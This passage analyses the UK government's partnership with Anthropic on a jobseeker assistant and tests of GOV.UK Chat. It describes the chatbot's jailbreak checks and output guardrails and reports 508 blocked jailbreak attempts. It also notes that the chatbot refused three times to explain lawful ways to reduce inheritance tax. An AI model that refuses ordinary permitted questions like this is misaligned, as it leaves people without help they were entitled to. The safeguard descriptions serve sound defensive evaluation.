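Kyle then met Anthropic four times in the first three months of 2025, according to DSIT's list of ministers' meetings (2025). On 6 January they discussed the aims of the Action Plan, and on 10 February they discussed the "upcoming MoU". The third was the signing of the memorandum. The fourth, on 21 March, covered AI regulation, "public sector transformation and public-private partnership". DSIT published its market notice four days later.

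That sequence looks less suggestive alongside Kyle's meetings with other technology companies. On a trip to San Francisco in March, he discussed the digital transformation of the public sector with OpenAI on the 19th, and public sector transformation with Nvidia on the same day as his fourth meeting with Anthropic. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted four meetings with Google that quarter, as many as with Anthropic, and two with OpenAI.

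Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025), which draws on documents released under freedom of information laws, reports that Anthropic had asked to meet both Kyle and the prime minister, Keir Starmer. Its talks with Kyle covered energy for data centres, the Action Plan, future AI summits and the new name of the AI Safety Institute. The article mentions no discussion of an assistant for jobseekers. When Kyle met Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives on 10 February, they talked about digital government and the GOV.UK App, which the tendered assistant was meant to fit into. Judging by these documents, OpenAI had at least as much early contact with Kyle about GOV.UK as Anthropic did.

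Ministers then seem to have had less contact with Anthropic. DSIT (2025) listed no meetings between its ministers and the company from April to June, while Kyle met OpenAI twice in April, once about AI in public services and "potential collaboration". He signed the memorandum with OpenAI on 21 July and met Anthropic again nine days later, less than three weeks before the tender opened. DSIT (2025) gave the purpose of the Anthropic meeting only as "to discuss AI".

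At least one other potential bidder or partner also discussed the government's plans with a senior official. DSIT (2025) records that Middleton spoke to Faculty AI, a British company, about AI agents on 28 May, following a demonstration by GDS.

There is almost no record of contact with Anthropic during the competition. DSIT (2025) listed no meeting between its senior officials and Anthropic from July to September. Kyle left the department in a reshuffle in early September, and his successor, Liz Kendall, was making introductory calls by the 8th, four days before bids closed. She met Anthropic on 16 September, but in a meeting about copyright with more than 20 other organisations. The lists are seriously limited because they cover only ministers and the most senior officials, so any contact between engineers at GDS and Anthropic would not appear in them.

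### Did the memorandum lead to the selection?

Anthropic's account comes closest to linking the assistant to the memorandum. The company wrote that it and DSIT had been "collaborating on how to bring AI into government services" since the signing, and called the assistant "one of the first major outcomes of that work". Narayan's answer about deliverables in March 2026 also suggests a link.

Neither statement is strong evidence, because Anthropic benefits from presenting a steady partnership and Narayan stopped short of attributing the assistant to the memorandum. Anthropic's version is also awkward for the government. If the assistant grew out of a year of joint work, Anthropic was working with the government on the same subject while rival bidders were writing their proposals. The memorandum's clause protecting later procurement decisions would do little to help those rivals. The Procurement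 Act's duty to remove unfair advantages might not help them either, because the Act's rules on early contact with suppliers are written for contracts above the threshold. It is more likely that Anthropic's announcement made the events sound more connected than they were.

The main argument that the memorandum and the tender ran separately is procedural. DSIT advertised the work openly and promised a technical evaluation, and neither Anthropic nor the memorandum appears in its public notices. The minister who signed the memorandum had left before bids closed. The idea also came separately from the Action Plan, which recommended national AI tenders a month before the signing, and Middleton had discussed agentic AI with Anthropic a month before that. On this account, the memorandum and the assistant are two results of the same policy, and Anthropic won because it had the best bid. That may well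 be true, but nobody outside government can check it without the evaluation scores.

However, a complete separation between the memorandum and the tender is hard to reconcile with DSIT's own description of the Scan stage. Officials wrote that partnerships with vendors were part of the preparation for the tender, and Anthropic had the only formal partnership of this type at the time. The talks announced in February and the talks that informed the March notice were both about AI and online public services, so they were probably connected.

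A more modest possibility remains, that early contact with AI companies, including Anthropic, shaped the tender. The evidence for this is better than for the alternatives because it comes from a procurement document written before anyone had won. Such influence would also help explain why DSIT asked for agentic systems and wanted companies with their own models, since companies that sell frontier models are likely to tell officials that they need them. But DSIT has published no record of what any vendor advised, and these requirements suited OpenAI and Google just as well as Anthropic. The scope later widened from young people to all jobseekers, in a period when ministers recorded more contact with OpenAI.

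So early contact can help explain the shape of the tender, but not why Anthropic won. GOV.UK Chat may explain that better than the memorandum does. GDS originally built the chatbot on OpenAI's technology, as PublicTechnology noted, and later moved it to Claude. The move seems to have happened before bids closed, because Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI admin helpers to boost convenience for citizens* (2025), published on 20 August, already named Anthropic as the chatbot's provider. DSIT's original plan, in March, was for an agentic version of the same chatbot. By the time the bids were evaluated, GDS staff probably had direct experience of building on Claude, and Anthropic had a working example to show them. OpenAI could have cited its earlier work on the same product, but GDS had chosen to stop using its technology there.

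Existing suppliers often have an advantage in public procurement, and often deserve it, since a product that already works is a good reason to trust its supplier. If Anthropic had this advantage, it could have won without signing the memorandum. On the available evidence, this seems more likely than not. The memorandum seems to have helped mostly by keeping the company in regular contact with the department while officials decided what to ask for.

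## The January 2026 agreement: the assistant and the joint engineering team

On 27 January 2026, DSIT and Anthropic each announced that they would build an AI assistant for jobseekers together. Neither published a contract, so the two announcements are the main public account of the agreement. They are consistent with each other, but nearly all the detail comes from Anthropic.

### What each side announced

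DSIT's press release, *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, gave the project two short paragraphs and was mostly about other work. It begins with a group of British AI researchers who would spend a year building tools for public services, with $1 million from Meta. Ian Murray's praise for "homegrown talent" referred to these researchers, not Anthropic. Anthropic wrote a full announcement about the assistant and the company's other work in Britain.

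| | DSIT's press release | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support through "crucial life moments", starting with jobseekers | Help with using government services, starting with employment |
| Help for jobseekers | Career advice and help with getting a job | Career advice, access to training and explanations of the support available |
| Choice | Entirely optional | Users can opt out at any time |
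| Timing | Pilot expected later in 2026 | No date |
| Origin | A "new partnership" | Builds on the memorandum |
| Model | No mention | Claude |
| Team | No mention | Anthropic engineers beside GDS staff, so that government can maintain the system itself |
| Memory | No mention | Keeps context from one visit to the next |
| Personal data | No mention | Users control what the assistant remembers |
| Routing | No mention | Directs people to services that suit their circumstances |

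The difference over the project's origin is understandable, because the department had just run an open competition and so had good reason to call the partnership new.

The number of assistants is less clear. DSIT referred to "AI assistants" in its summary and to one "dedicated assistant tool" further down. PublicTechnology took this to mean that a suite of tools would follow the first, which fits the phrase about life moments.

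Both sides published the same quotation from Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK, Ireland and Northern Europe, so they probably coordinated their texts. This gives Anthropic's additional claims some weight. Earlier government documents also support parts of them, since ministers had asked for a "hybrid team" in August 2025 and DSIT had asked in the tender notice for "tailored guidance". But the following claims came from the company alone that day:

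- the link to the memorandum
- the memory between visits
- users' control over their data
- routing to other services
- the goal of independent maintenance.

The claim about data matters most. The assistant is meant to be a government service, so the government will have to give users control over their data, but in January only Anthropic, the supplier, had promised it. The promise is also ambiguous, because Anthropic mentioned opting out in a sentence about data and may have meant only that users can control what the assistant stores. DSIT's word "optional" clearly covers whether people use the assistant.

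### An illustrative example: returning to work

This example is invented, because neither DSIT nor Anthropic has described a session with the assistant step by step. Maria, 46, gave up her job as a hotel receptionist eight years ago to look after her mother. She now wants to work again, ideally part-time, and claims Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes.

Maria types that she wants to go back to work and doesn't know where to begin. A question-answering chatbot would treat this as a request for information and give her a short summary about looking for work, with several pages to read. GOV.UK Chat, for example, uses only GOV.UK guidance and links to the relevant pages with each answer, according to the UK government's guide for users. An agentic assistant would first ask what she did at the hotel, how many hours she can manage and how far she can travel. It would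 then suggest a plan, perhaps with three kinds of job that use her experience with customers.

She likes the idea of working as a receptionist at a doctors' surgery, but her computer skills are out of date. If she asked the chatbot about free courses, it could explain who qualifies, but she would have to work out whether she did. The assistant would compare the rules with what she had already said and send her to the right place to apply. The chatbot could also explain in general how wages affect Universal Credit. The assistant could explain the effect of working a 20-hour week, and direct her to a jobcentre adviser if the answer depended on facts it didn't have.

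If Maria came back three weeks later with a place on a course, the assistant would remember the plan and move on to the next step, such as her CV. GOV.UK Chat also uses a person's earlier messages to interpret new questions, until they clear the chat. But it doesn't work from a plan, so Maria would have to know what to ask next.

An assistant that works like this can also go wrong in more ways. Maria can check a wrong answer from the chatbot against the linked page, and the damage may end there. But if the assistant wrongly records that she is still a full-time carer, every later suggestion could be wrong, and she couldn't catch the mistake by checking the guidance. She would need to be able to see and correct what it remembers about her, which is a good practical reason for the control Anthropic promised.

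In this example, the assistant never applies for a job or fills in a form for Maria, because neither announcement promised that it would.

### Who builds it and who could own it

Anthropic said its engineers would work with civil servants and software developers at GDS "throughout the engagement". It described building AI expertise inside government as a central goal, so that government could maintain the assistant without the company.

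This is a much closer arrangement than the one for GOV.UK Chat. Baroness Lloyd told Parliament in October 2025, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament, that civil servants were developing it entirely within GDS. In its published record of the chatbot, GDS described Anthropic's role as general advice on using the company's products. Anthropic's engineers would help build the jobseeker assistant itself. GDS staff could learn more this way than from occasional advice, but Anthropic's engineers would also make design decisions whose consequences the government would have to deal with.

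The government has said that it will own the product and the intellectual property, but without the contract nobody outside can see exactly what that covers. In a project like this, it could reasonably include:

- **Code:** the software that connects the chat window to the model, to government guidance and to other services.
- **Prompts:** the written instructions that the model receives with each conversation, such as an instruction never to guess whether someone qualifies for a benefit.
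- **Tests:** sample conversations, with agreed standards for a good answer, that developers run again after every change.
- **Data:** records of how people use the assistant, within the limits of data protection law.

The government also has the skills of its staff, but those staff can leave. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government told MPs in October 2025 that government needs digital expertise to be a better customer, but has to compete for it with companies that can pay much more (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Digital centre of Government*, 2025). A GDS developer who has spent a year building an agent with Anthropic's engineers will be attractive to other employers, possibly including Anthropic. The government will keep the skills it gains only if enough of these developers stay or write down what they know.

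The government would still rent the model. The assistant would send Maria's words to Claude, which would return the text of a reply. Anthropic trains Claude, sets its price and decides when to retire a version, so GDS could "independently maintain" only what surrounds the model. Without Anthropic's help, GDS staff could correct a prompt, repair a link to a training provider or add advice for people who have just moved house, but they could not repair a fault inside the model or keep an old version running after Anthropic withdrew it.

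How much this matters depends on how easily GDS could replace Claude. GDS has changed suppliers at least once, when it moved GOV.UK Chat from OpenAI's technology to Anthropic's. Lloyd said GDS had considered models from several suppliers for the chatbot and chose between them on performance, security, data protection, cost and government standards.

An agentic assistant would probably be harder to move to another company's model than a chatbot. A chatbot's model has to write a good answer from a page of guidance, but an agent's model also chooses which question to ask, which service to suggest and when to stop. Two models that write equally well may make different choices, so developers would have to retest whole conversations. Good tests would therefore be the most valuable thing for the government to own, because GDS could use them to find out within days how well another model did the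 job. The move would also be easier if the assistant's memories, such as Maria's plan, were stored as ordinary text in a government database, which any model can read. Storing them in a feature of Anthropic's own product would make the move slower and more expensive.

### The concern about dependence

The best-known critics of the British government's dependence on suppliers have mainly discussed other companies, or foreign technology in general. Their arguments still apply to the jobseeker assistant, though some apply better than others.

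Davies put the concern most generally, telling the committee that government often fails to understand "the long-term path dependencies" that a single purchase creates. Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, suggested that government was therefore not set up to avoid being locked in to suppliers, and he agreed that this had often been true. She also said that the public sector spent £26 billion on digital and data in 2023, with only 20% going on permanent staff. Davies thought there was often a reasonable case for outsourcing, but that training more people internally could be better. His evidence supports having a joint team at least as much as it supports the worry about Anthropic.

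In *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* (2026), Onwurah pointed out that Palantir, the American data company, first supplied its services during the pandemic for a nominal £1 and had since won more than £500 million in public contracts. She argued that relying on a few suppliers weakens the government's position on price, stifles competition and creates a single point of failure. She didn't mention Anthropic, but Palantir's £1 start clearly resembles the £0 tender for the assistant. However, she objects to the NHS contract because it places core data operations on Palantir's proprietary systems, whereas the government says it will own the assistant. A careers adviser that stopped working for a week would also do less harm than a hospital system that did.

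Her committee called for compulsory new competitions and open-source standards to end repeated supplier lock-in in its June 2026 report, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. It wanted the government to "retain the ability to pick and choose individual suppliers", as quoted in Nation.Cymru's *MPs warn Palantir's role in public services is 'unacceptable point of weakness'*.

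The assistant also depends on the United States. In a Westminster debate on 10 March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), Onwurah named Anthropic among the major AI companies with headquarters abroad. She said that every AI model then being deployed in the public sector was proprietary, meaning only its owner can inspect or change it. She warned that American export rules could immediately cut British organisations off from software and AI tools.

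In February, weeks after British ministers announced their partnership with Anthropic, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump ordered federal departments to stop using its tools. *Tech and the special relationship* (Piper, 2026) treated this as a lesson for Britain about how fragile its AI plans could be.

Onwurah's warning about export rules proved right within about three months. On 12 June the US government cut off access to Anthropic's most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) described this as Washington's first effective use of a "kill switch" on foreign users. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* (2026) linked the order to Britain's over-reliance on American technology. The New Statesman (2026) warned that countries such as Britain could be tied by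 contract to American suppliers and still be shut out of some of their technology. Both models were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

DSIT and Anthropic had not said which version of Claude the assistant would use, so it is unclear whether the order affected the project. If the service used an older model, it might have carried on as normal. But the episode showed that an American government would do this to users in an allied country. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, MPs on Onwurah's committee wrote in July that it had exposed "shortcomings" in the UK government's approach to technology sovereignty.

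### The replies

Anthropic's reply to the concern is that it will transfer skills to GDS staff. If that happens, it is a good answer to the fear that only the supplier will understand the assistant. It does not address the risk of an order from the US government, because skilled staff would still need a model to connect to.

Being able to replace the model is a better answer to that problem. Replying to Onwurah in the March debate, Kanishka Narayan defined technology sovereignty as "strategic leverage" and described three steps towards it: securing enough of the critical inputs, such as chips, then having several suppliers so that the country can bargain, and finally building the most critical things itself. Onwurah asked him whether a large language model had to be British. He replied that there was no yes-or-no answer, partly because nobody yet knew whether the best capabilities would stay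 in closed models or be available in open ones too.

By Narayan's own standard, the assistant needs a second supplier. A different American model would protect the government against a price rise or a dispute with Anthropic, but might fall under the same export controls. An open model running on computers in Britain would be much harder for a foreign government to switch off, but GDS would have to run it and accept any loss of quality. Neither announcement mentioned a backup model.

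Ministers have also pointed to the way they buy technology. In addition to DSIT's AI Commercial Strategy, a cross-government directive of March 2026 told departments to prioritise UK AI suppliers, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. These measures came too late to affect the choice of Anthropic, but they could still affect who gets later work on the assistant.

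On 31 August 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, announced the first competitions in a scheme for British AI companies, described in the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The £100 million is the most that the scheme can spend over its lifetime, as Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) makes clear. The first four competitions cover:

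- productivity in the NHS
- more efficient use of computing power
- AI in defence systems
- the security and resilience of AI agents.

The scheme's terms are nearly the opposite of those for the jobseeker assistant. British firms can receive money upfront where appropriate and keep the intellectual property they create, whereas Anthropic works on the assistant for free and the government keeps the product. The scheme addresses the complaint that small firms cannot afford unpaid work. It does less to reduce supplier dependence, because a department that relies on a British company's proprietary system still depends on one supplier, even if no foreign government can intervene.

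None of the four competitions is for a careers assistant or a British replacement for Claude. The agent security competition is the most relevant, since GDS could use tools for testing AI agents whichever model it chooses. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* noted that Britain and Europe still rely heavily on American companies despite the political rhetoric. For now, the realistic aim is to make it possible to replace Anthropic as the assistant's supplier.

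### Amodei's warning about jobs

The day before the announcements, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of AI, including the danger to jobs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, called it a must-read, more for its remedies than its warnings. The Register noted the awkward timing in its article on the jobseeker assistant, which Briefly reposted as *Anthropic helps UK.gov to build chatbot for job seekers*. The article quoted Amodei's prediction that the short-term transition would be "unusually painful compared to past technologies".

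Amodei's argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* is more careful than that phrase suggests. He accepts that workers have always recovered from new technology. When machines took over farming, people moved to factories and later to offices. He expects AI to be different because it is improving faster than people can retrain. It also affects many kinds of mental work at once, so a graduate who cannot find an entry-level job in finance may not find one in law or consulting either. He adds that AI companies quickly train away the weaknesses that would otherwise leave work for humans.

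Amodei had predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In the essay he agrees that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet, and that speed alone doesn't prevent an eventual recovery. He also considers the main objections, such as slow adoption by businesses and continuing demand for physical work and a human touch, but thinks most of these factors would only delay the job losses. His remedies include better data on job losses, efforts by companies to reassign staff, philanthropy and higher taxes on those who gain most.

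In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. This is compatible with Amodei's warnings, because McCrory was describing the present and Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, though Fortune (2026) presented the two positions as in sharp tension.

A company can warn of job losses and help people find work without being hypocritical, but it should expect some scepticism when it offers a remedy for a problem it contributes to. It is harder to say whether the remedy fits the problem as Amodei describes it. He thinks the transition will hurt partly because "humans and labor markets are slow to react", and an assistant that gets people like Maria to a suitable course or vacancy sooner would help with that. But he also fears that AI will affect people according to their general ability, which retraining cannot easily change,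 and that it will be good at the new jobs as well as the old ones. If he is right, better careers advice will help only as long as there are enough suitable jobs to recommend.

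## What tests of GOV.UK Chat show

The closest measured evidence of how Claude serves the British public comes from GOV.UK Chat, the government's question-answering chatbot. It differs from the jobseeker assistant in that GDS built it itself and it only explains published guidance, but both run on the same family of models. GDS has published figures from two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat.

### How the chatbot answers a question

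GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which may be out of date or describe another country's rules. Software from the Government Digital Service (GDS) first looks up the relevant guidance, then gives it to the model with an instruction to use nothing else. The steps below come from GDS's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official record of the system, and *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), and from *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a page of notes for developers.

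1. The software scans the question for personal data, such as an email address or a 16-digit card number, and rejects the question if it finds any. Claude then judges whether the user is trying to trick the system into misbehaving, which developers call a jailbreak.
2. Claude sorts the question by type. Greetings, requests for advice and harmful questions each get their own kind of reply, and an ambiguous question gets a question back. Only a genuine query about government guidance goes on to the next step.
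3. A search program compares the question with about 700,000 short extracts from roughly 100,000 GOV.UK pages. It matches by meaning, so "I lost my job" can find a page about redundancy. Weightings chosen by GDS then move current and authoritative pages up the list.
4. Claude writes an answer from the best extracts and links to the pages they came from. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the answer should be partial too.
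5. Claude checks the finished answer, in a separate pass, against a list of rules. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

Claude relies on the extracts to write its answer, so it cannot mention an exception if the search misses the page that contains it. The final check may not catch the omission, because the rules that GDS gives as examples concern personal data, illegal activity, political content and tone.

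The model runs inside Amazon cloud accounts that the Government Digital Service (GDS) controls. According to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice* (2025), Anthropic cannot see the questions or the answers. The chatbot also cannot access other departments' services, such as a person's Universal Credit account.

### From OpenAI's models to Claude

GDS designed the first public pilot around OpenAI models. *Pilot technical architecture*, an early design document, specified one for writing the answers, and *Output guardrails* specified another, GPT-4o, for checking them.

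*Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025), a developers' note dated 14 July 2025, shows that the chatbot was running on Claude by then. The tender for the jobseeker assistant opened five weeks later, so GDS staff had worked with Claude before they evaluated the bids. They used it through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several companies through one common interface. In July they replaced that interface with Anthropic's own software kit because some of Claude's features didn't work properly without it. This was a sensible engineering decision, though it probably made it slightly harder to change supplier later.

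Baroness Lloyd, a minister, told Parliament that Claude was chosen on criteria such as performance and cost, which would apply to almost any software purchase. Sam Dub, the chatbot's lead product manager, gave a little more detail in reply to a reader of Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). He wrote that the team had tested a range of models, including open-source ones, and had chosen the most accurate one that was fast enough. Neither gave comparative scores.

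In the official record, GDS entered the "procurement procedure type" as "Anthropic Joint Innovation Vehicle", where one would expect something like "open competition", and did not explain the term. The name suggests an arrangement made for this one company. If that arrangement came out of the memorandum, the memorandum's most direct result may have been the chatbot's move to Claude, and the experience gained there may have helped Anthropic win the tender. But the name alone can't establish this. According to the same record, Anthropic gave engineering support as well as general advice, which is more than Lloyd's phrase "entirely within the Government Digital Service" might suggest.

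Lloyd used that phrase on 30 October 2025 in replies to two written questions from the House of Lords, HL11067 and HL11068. One was about what ethical and legal assessment the government had made of Anthropic's use of copyright works to train Claude before it awarded the company a contract for the chatbot. In the answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lloyd wrote that GDS "recognises the importance" of such considerations. She then listed the criteria for choosing a model, which did not include copyright. She mentioned no assessment, which suggests that there was none specific to Anthropic, although one of the criteria, alignment with government standards, might cover copyright.

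The government's policy on copyright was unsettled at the time, which may explain her caution. In late 2024 ministers had preferred to let AI developers train on copyright works unless the owners opted out. Most of the creative industries rejected the idea, and Parliament then required the government to report on its progress, which it did in March 2026, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). A finding in October 2025 that a supplier had trained its model improperly would have prejudged that work.

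The other question was which alternative suppliers GDS had considered and whether it had assessed British ones. Lloyd named OpenAI as the earlier supplier and mentioned "multiple suppliers" without naming any others. On British developers, she wrote only that the government continued to engage with them and remained open to collaboration. The question followed press criticism that month. Hersey (2025), in *UK government's flawed chatbot sows doubt around AI sovereignty and trust*, pointed out that a deal presented as part of Britain's AI sovereignty appeared to have produced a chatbot built on American technology and hosted in Ireland.

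Lloyd did not reply that no British model was good enough, though that may well have been true. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, later tested general-purpose models on more than 22,000 computer-generated questions about government services. Smaller models often did about as well as large commercial ones and cost less, and the institute advised governments to avoid long contracts with whichever company was temporarily ahead.

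### The two public pilots

The first pilot put the chatbot on the GOV.UK website in late 2024, for questions about business rules and support. ICAEW's *Government tests AI chatbot for tax and other questions* (2024) reported that up to 15,000 people could take part. The second pilot put it in a test version of the GOV.UK App for iPhones in October 2025. By then it ran on Claude and covered guidance for the general public.

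| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers that staff reviewed | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

GDS usually combines the figures from the two pilots, giving more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions. Those totals are correct, but about 94% of the users and 90% of the questions came from the pilot that used OpenAI's models. The public evidence on Claude from this period comes from 641 people over four weeks.

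In the website pilot, the staff watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each and asked 15 others to keep diaries for a week. In the app pilot, they showed 144 people answers at different speeds. Some website users had got no answer because the chatbot couldn't handle the way they phrased their questions, so the team changed it to ask for clarification. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope.

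GDS reported that 73% of app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages match 33 and 29 of the 45 people who answered the survey. With so few responses, the true figure for usefulness could easily be anywhere from about 59% to 84%, even if those 45 were typical of all 641 users, and people who answer surveys often aren't typical. Nearly 70% of users had already called the 2023 prototype useful, so there is no good evidence that two more years of work made people like it more.

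Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. Users tolerated this but were more satisfied when the team simulated faster replies. Commercial chatbots usually hide the delay by showing the first words while the model is still writing the rest. GDS can't simply do this because its last safety check needs the whole answer.

Users made 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot across the two pilots, about one for every 52 questions, and GDS reported that its safeguards stopped all of them. This is a strong result for a public service, but it covers only the attempts that GDS identified, and most members of the public have little skill at jailbreaking. The AI Security Institute and a separate security review also tested the chatbot and found it resilient, but both warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

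### What 90% accuracy means

GDS's main result is that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics. The staff credit both their own data scientists and better models. They changed the search, the instructions and the checks in the same period as they changed supplier, so the increase doesn't measure how much better Claude is than the OpenAI models it replaced.

Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers together. One of the tools is a language model that scores each answer on several measures, including factual precision (how much of what the answer states is correct) and factual recall (how much of what it should have stated is there). GDS counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. It said many of the failures were incomplete answers to questions with several parts.

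This is a demanding standard, so 90% is more impressive than it first sounds. Still, about 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong or incomplete. The chatbot would answer 880 of every 1,000 questions within its scope and leave 120 unanswered. If the 90% applies to the answers it gives, 792 people would get a full and correct answer and 88 would get a wrong or incomplete one.

GDS has not published how many of the 88 would be harmless. Omitting one accepted form of payment from an answer about passport renewal would be a nuisance, but omitting an income limit could cost someone thousands of pounds. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, a commentary by an advisory firm, points out that the average does not show whether the errors fall on trivial questions or on ones about tax, visas and benefits. The Open Data Institute found that the general models it tested were mostly accurate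 but sometimes badly wrong. It did not test GOV.UK Chat, whose restriction to official guidance should help it avoid such errors. GDS wrote that its chatbot beats popular consumer assistants on government questions, but gave no scores for those assistants.

### The launch and the outside tests

The Government Digital Service opened the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK App on 26 March 2026 without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. Its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reported that in those seven weeks more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and that the chatbot had performed at "the same level" as in the pilot. If so, it had probably given around 1,300 faulty answers by the official launch, or fewer if many questions were outside its scope.

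The government hopes that the chatbot will take pressure off helplines. Its press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), stated that some call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. During the quiet launch it was handling about 300 questions a day. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users in May, so fewer than 2% of them had tried the chatbot. That was before any advertising, but the Government Digital Service has released little since. In its 1 July post, *GOV.UK app* (2026), staff wrote that "thousands" of people were using the chatbot and gave no new accuracy figure.

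*Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app*, which the Government Digital Service (GDS) published in August 2026, still called the chatbot experimental and referred to a "small, unavoidable risk of inaccuracy". Inaccuracy in one answer in ten is not a small risk, at least by the strict standard GDS chose.

Outsiders began testing the chatbot as soon as it launched, mostly on tax. The Times asked what would happen to someone's tax-free childcare if their income rose by £1,000 from £99,000. According to Public Sector Network, the chatbot replied that the person would stay eligible because no upper limit affected them at that level. In fact, anyone who expects an adjusted net income above £100,000 is ineligible. The person in the question would be exactly at that limit, so the chatbot may have been right that they would stay eligible, but a parent who relied on its answer could lose the support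 with the next small pay rise. Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, told the newspaper that such answers were "misleading" and looked like advice. DSIT disputed this and said the chatbot had answered Neidle's questions appropriately, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) ran its own test that month. Its report, *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), praised a full and correct answer about tax on bank interest. The chatbot also told testers that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax, but the tax authority, HMRC, generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so there may be a large bill. When asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension must repay the winter fuel payment, the chatbot began with a confident no and mentioned only further down that the answer depends on the person's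 total income. LITRG found accuracy below 90%, but it used a small sample and gave no percentage.

When the consumer organisation Which? tested GOV.UK Chat, the chatbot refused three times to say how to reduce inheritance tax, even after the writer reworded the question. Its answer about rental income gave the right thresholds but left out that a landlord must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting actual expenses. Which? also explained that a taxpayer who makes a mistake after relying on the chatbot still owes the tax and perhaps a penalty, and is unlikely to avoid paying by blaming the chatbot, because it tells everyone to check the linked guidance.

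These tests are small and mostly cover tax, so they can't disprove a figure of 90% for all topics. But LITRG and Which? asked common questions, and their results give examples of the faulty answers in the other 10%. These answers were fluent and partly right, which makes their errors harder to spot than nonsense. Many people will be inclined to believe them. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of the UK public, found that between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted information from language models at least somewhat on subjects including public services and legal matters.

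According to Public Sector Network, Ian Murray, the minister responsible, told The Times before the launch that the chatbot had been tested "to essentially destruction" and was far more accurate than people. The first claim exaggerates a serious testing programme. GDS has published no comparison with human advisers to support the second, and a helpline adviser can ask about the caller's income before answering.

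### How far the results carry over to the jobseeker assistant

Some of these results are encouraging for the jobseeker assistant. GDS has shown that it can run Claude for the public inside its own cloud accounts, block crude attacks and improve a product by measuring its performance. GOV.UK Chat's search and safety checks could also be useful in the assistant, and jobseekers will ask many ordinary questions about benefits and training that GOV.UK Chat already handles.

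The accuracy figure carries over much less well to the assistant, because GDS designed GOV.UK Chat to give no advice, whereas Anthropic promised that the assistant would give "tailored advice". Assessors can compare an answer about childcare with the published rules, but they can't check on GOV.UK whether a 46-year-old former receptionist should retrain. To judge such advice, GDS would need careers experts and would have to follow people for months to see whether they found suitable work.

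Memory is also largely untested. GOV.UK Chat can refer back to earlier messages, but people in the app pilot asked only about four questions each over the four weeks, and users since the launch have asked about two. Old messages can also make answers less accurate, so *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the government's user guide, suggests clearing the chat before asking about something new. It gives no figure for the effect. The jobseeker assistant couldn't rely on this remedy, because it is supposed to remember people between visits.

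Errors also add up when a system works through several steps. Suppose an assistant had to get five things right, such as a person's experience, their eligibility for a course, its start date, its cost and its effect on their benefits. If each had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all five would be right only 59% of the time. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because real steps aren't independent and a well-designed assistant would stop to confirm details with the user. But it shows why accuracy that is acceptable in a chatbot may be too low for an agent.

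GDS may eventually face these problems in GOV.UK Chat too. Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations* reported that GDS has written of the chatbot evolving "from providing answers to performing actions". In the version tested so far, users still take every action themselves, so they have a chance to notice a mistake before acting on it.

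## What is on record about the pilot during 2026

GDS wrote up the pilots of GOV.UK Chat in detail, but it has published almost nothing about testing the jobseeker assistant. The best evidence of a test is a short answer to Parliament on 16 March 2026, in which Ian Murray wrote that GDS was already running a pilot of "the GOV.UK AI assistant" and that the pilot would end soon. He did not say how many people were taking part or who they were, and the government does not appear to have published any findings since.

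### Which pilot Murray meant

In written question 119139, an MP asked how the pilot "developed with Anthropic" might affect user satisfaction, call centre volumes and the accuracy of information. Murray replied that GDS would "evaluate the concept" after the pilot ended. For now, he said, the aim was to learn whether the technology could help people through "complex life events". He said the "final reporting" would consider accuracy and value. He gave no figures, did not address call centre volumes and did not promise to publish the reporting.

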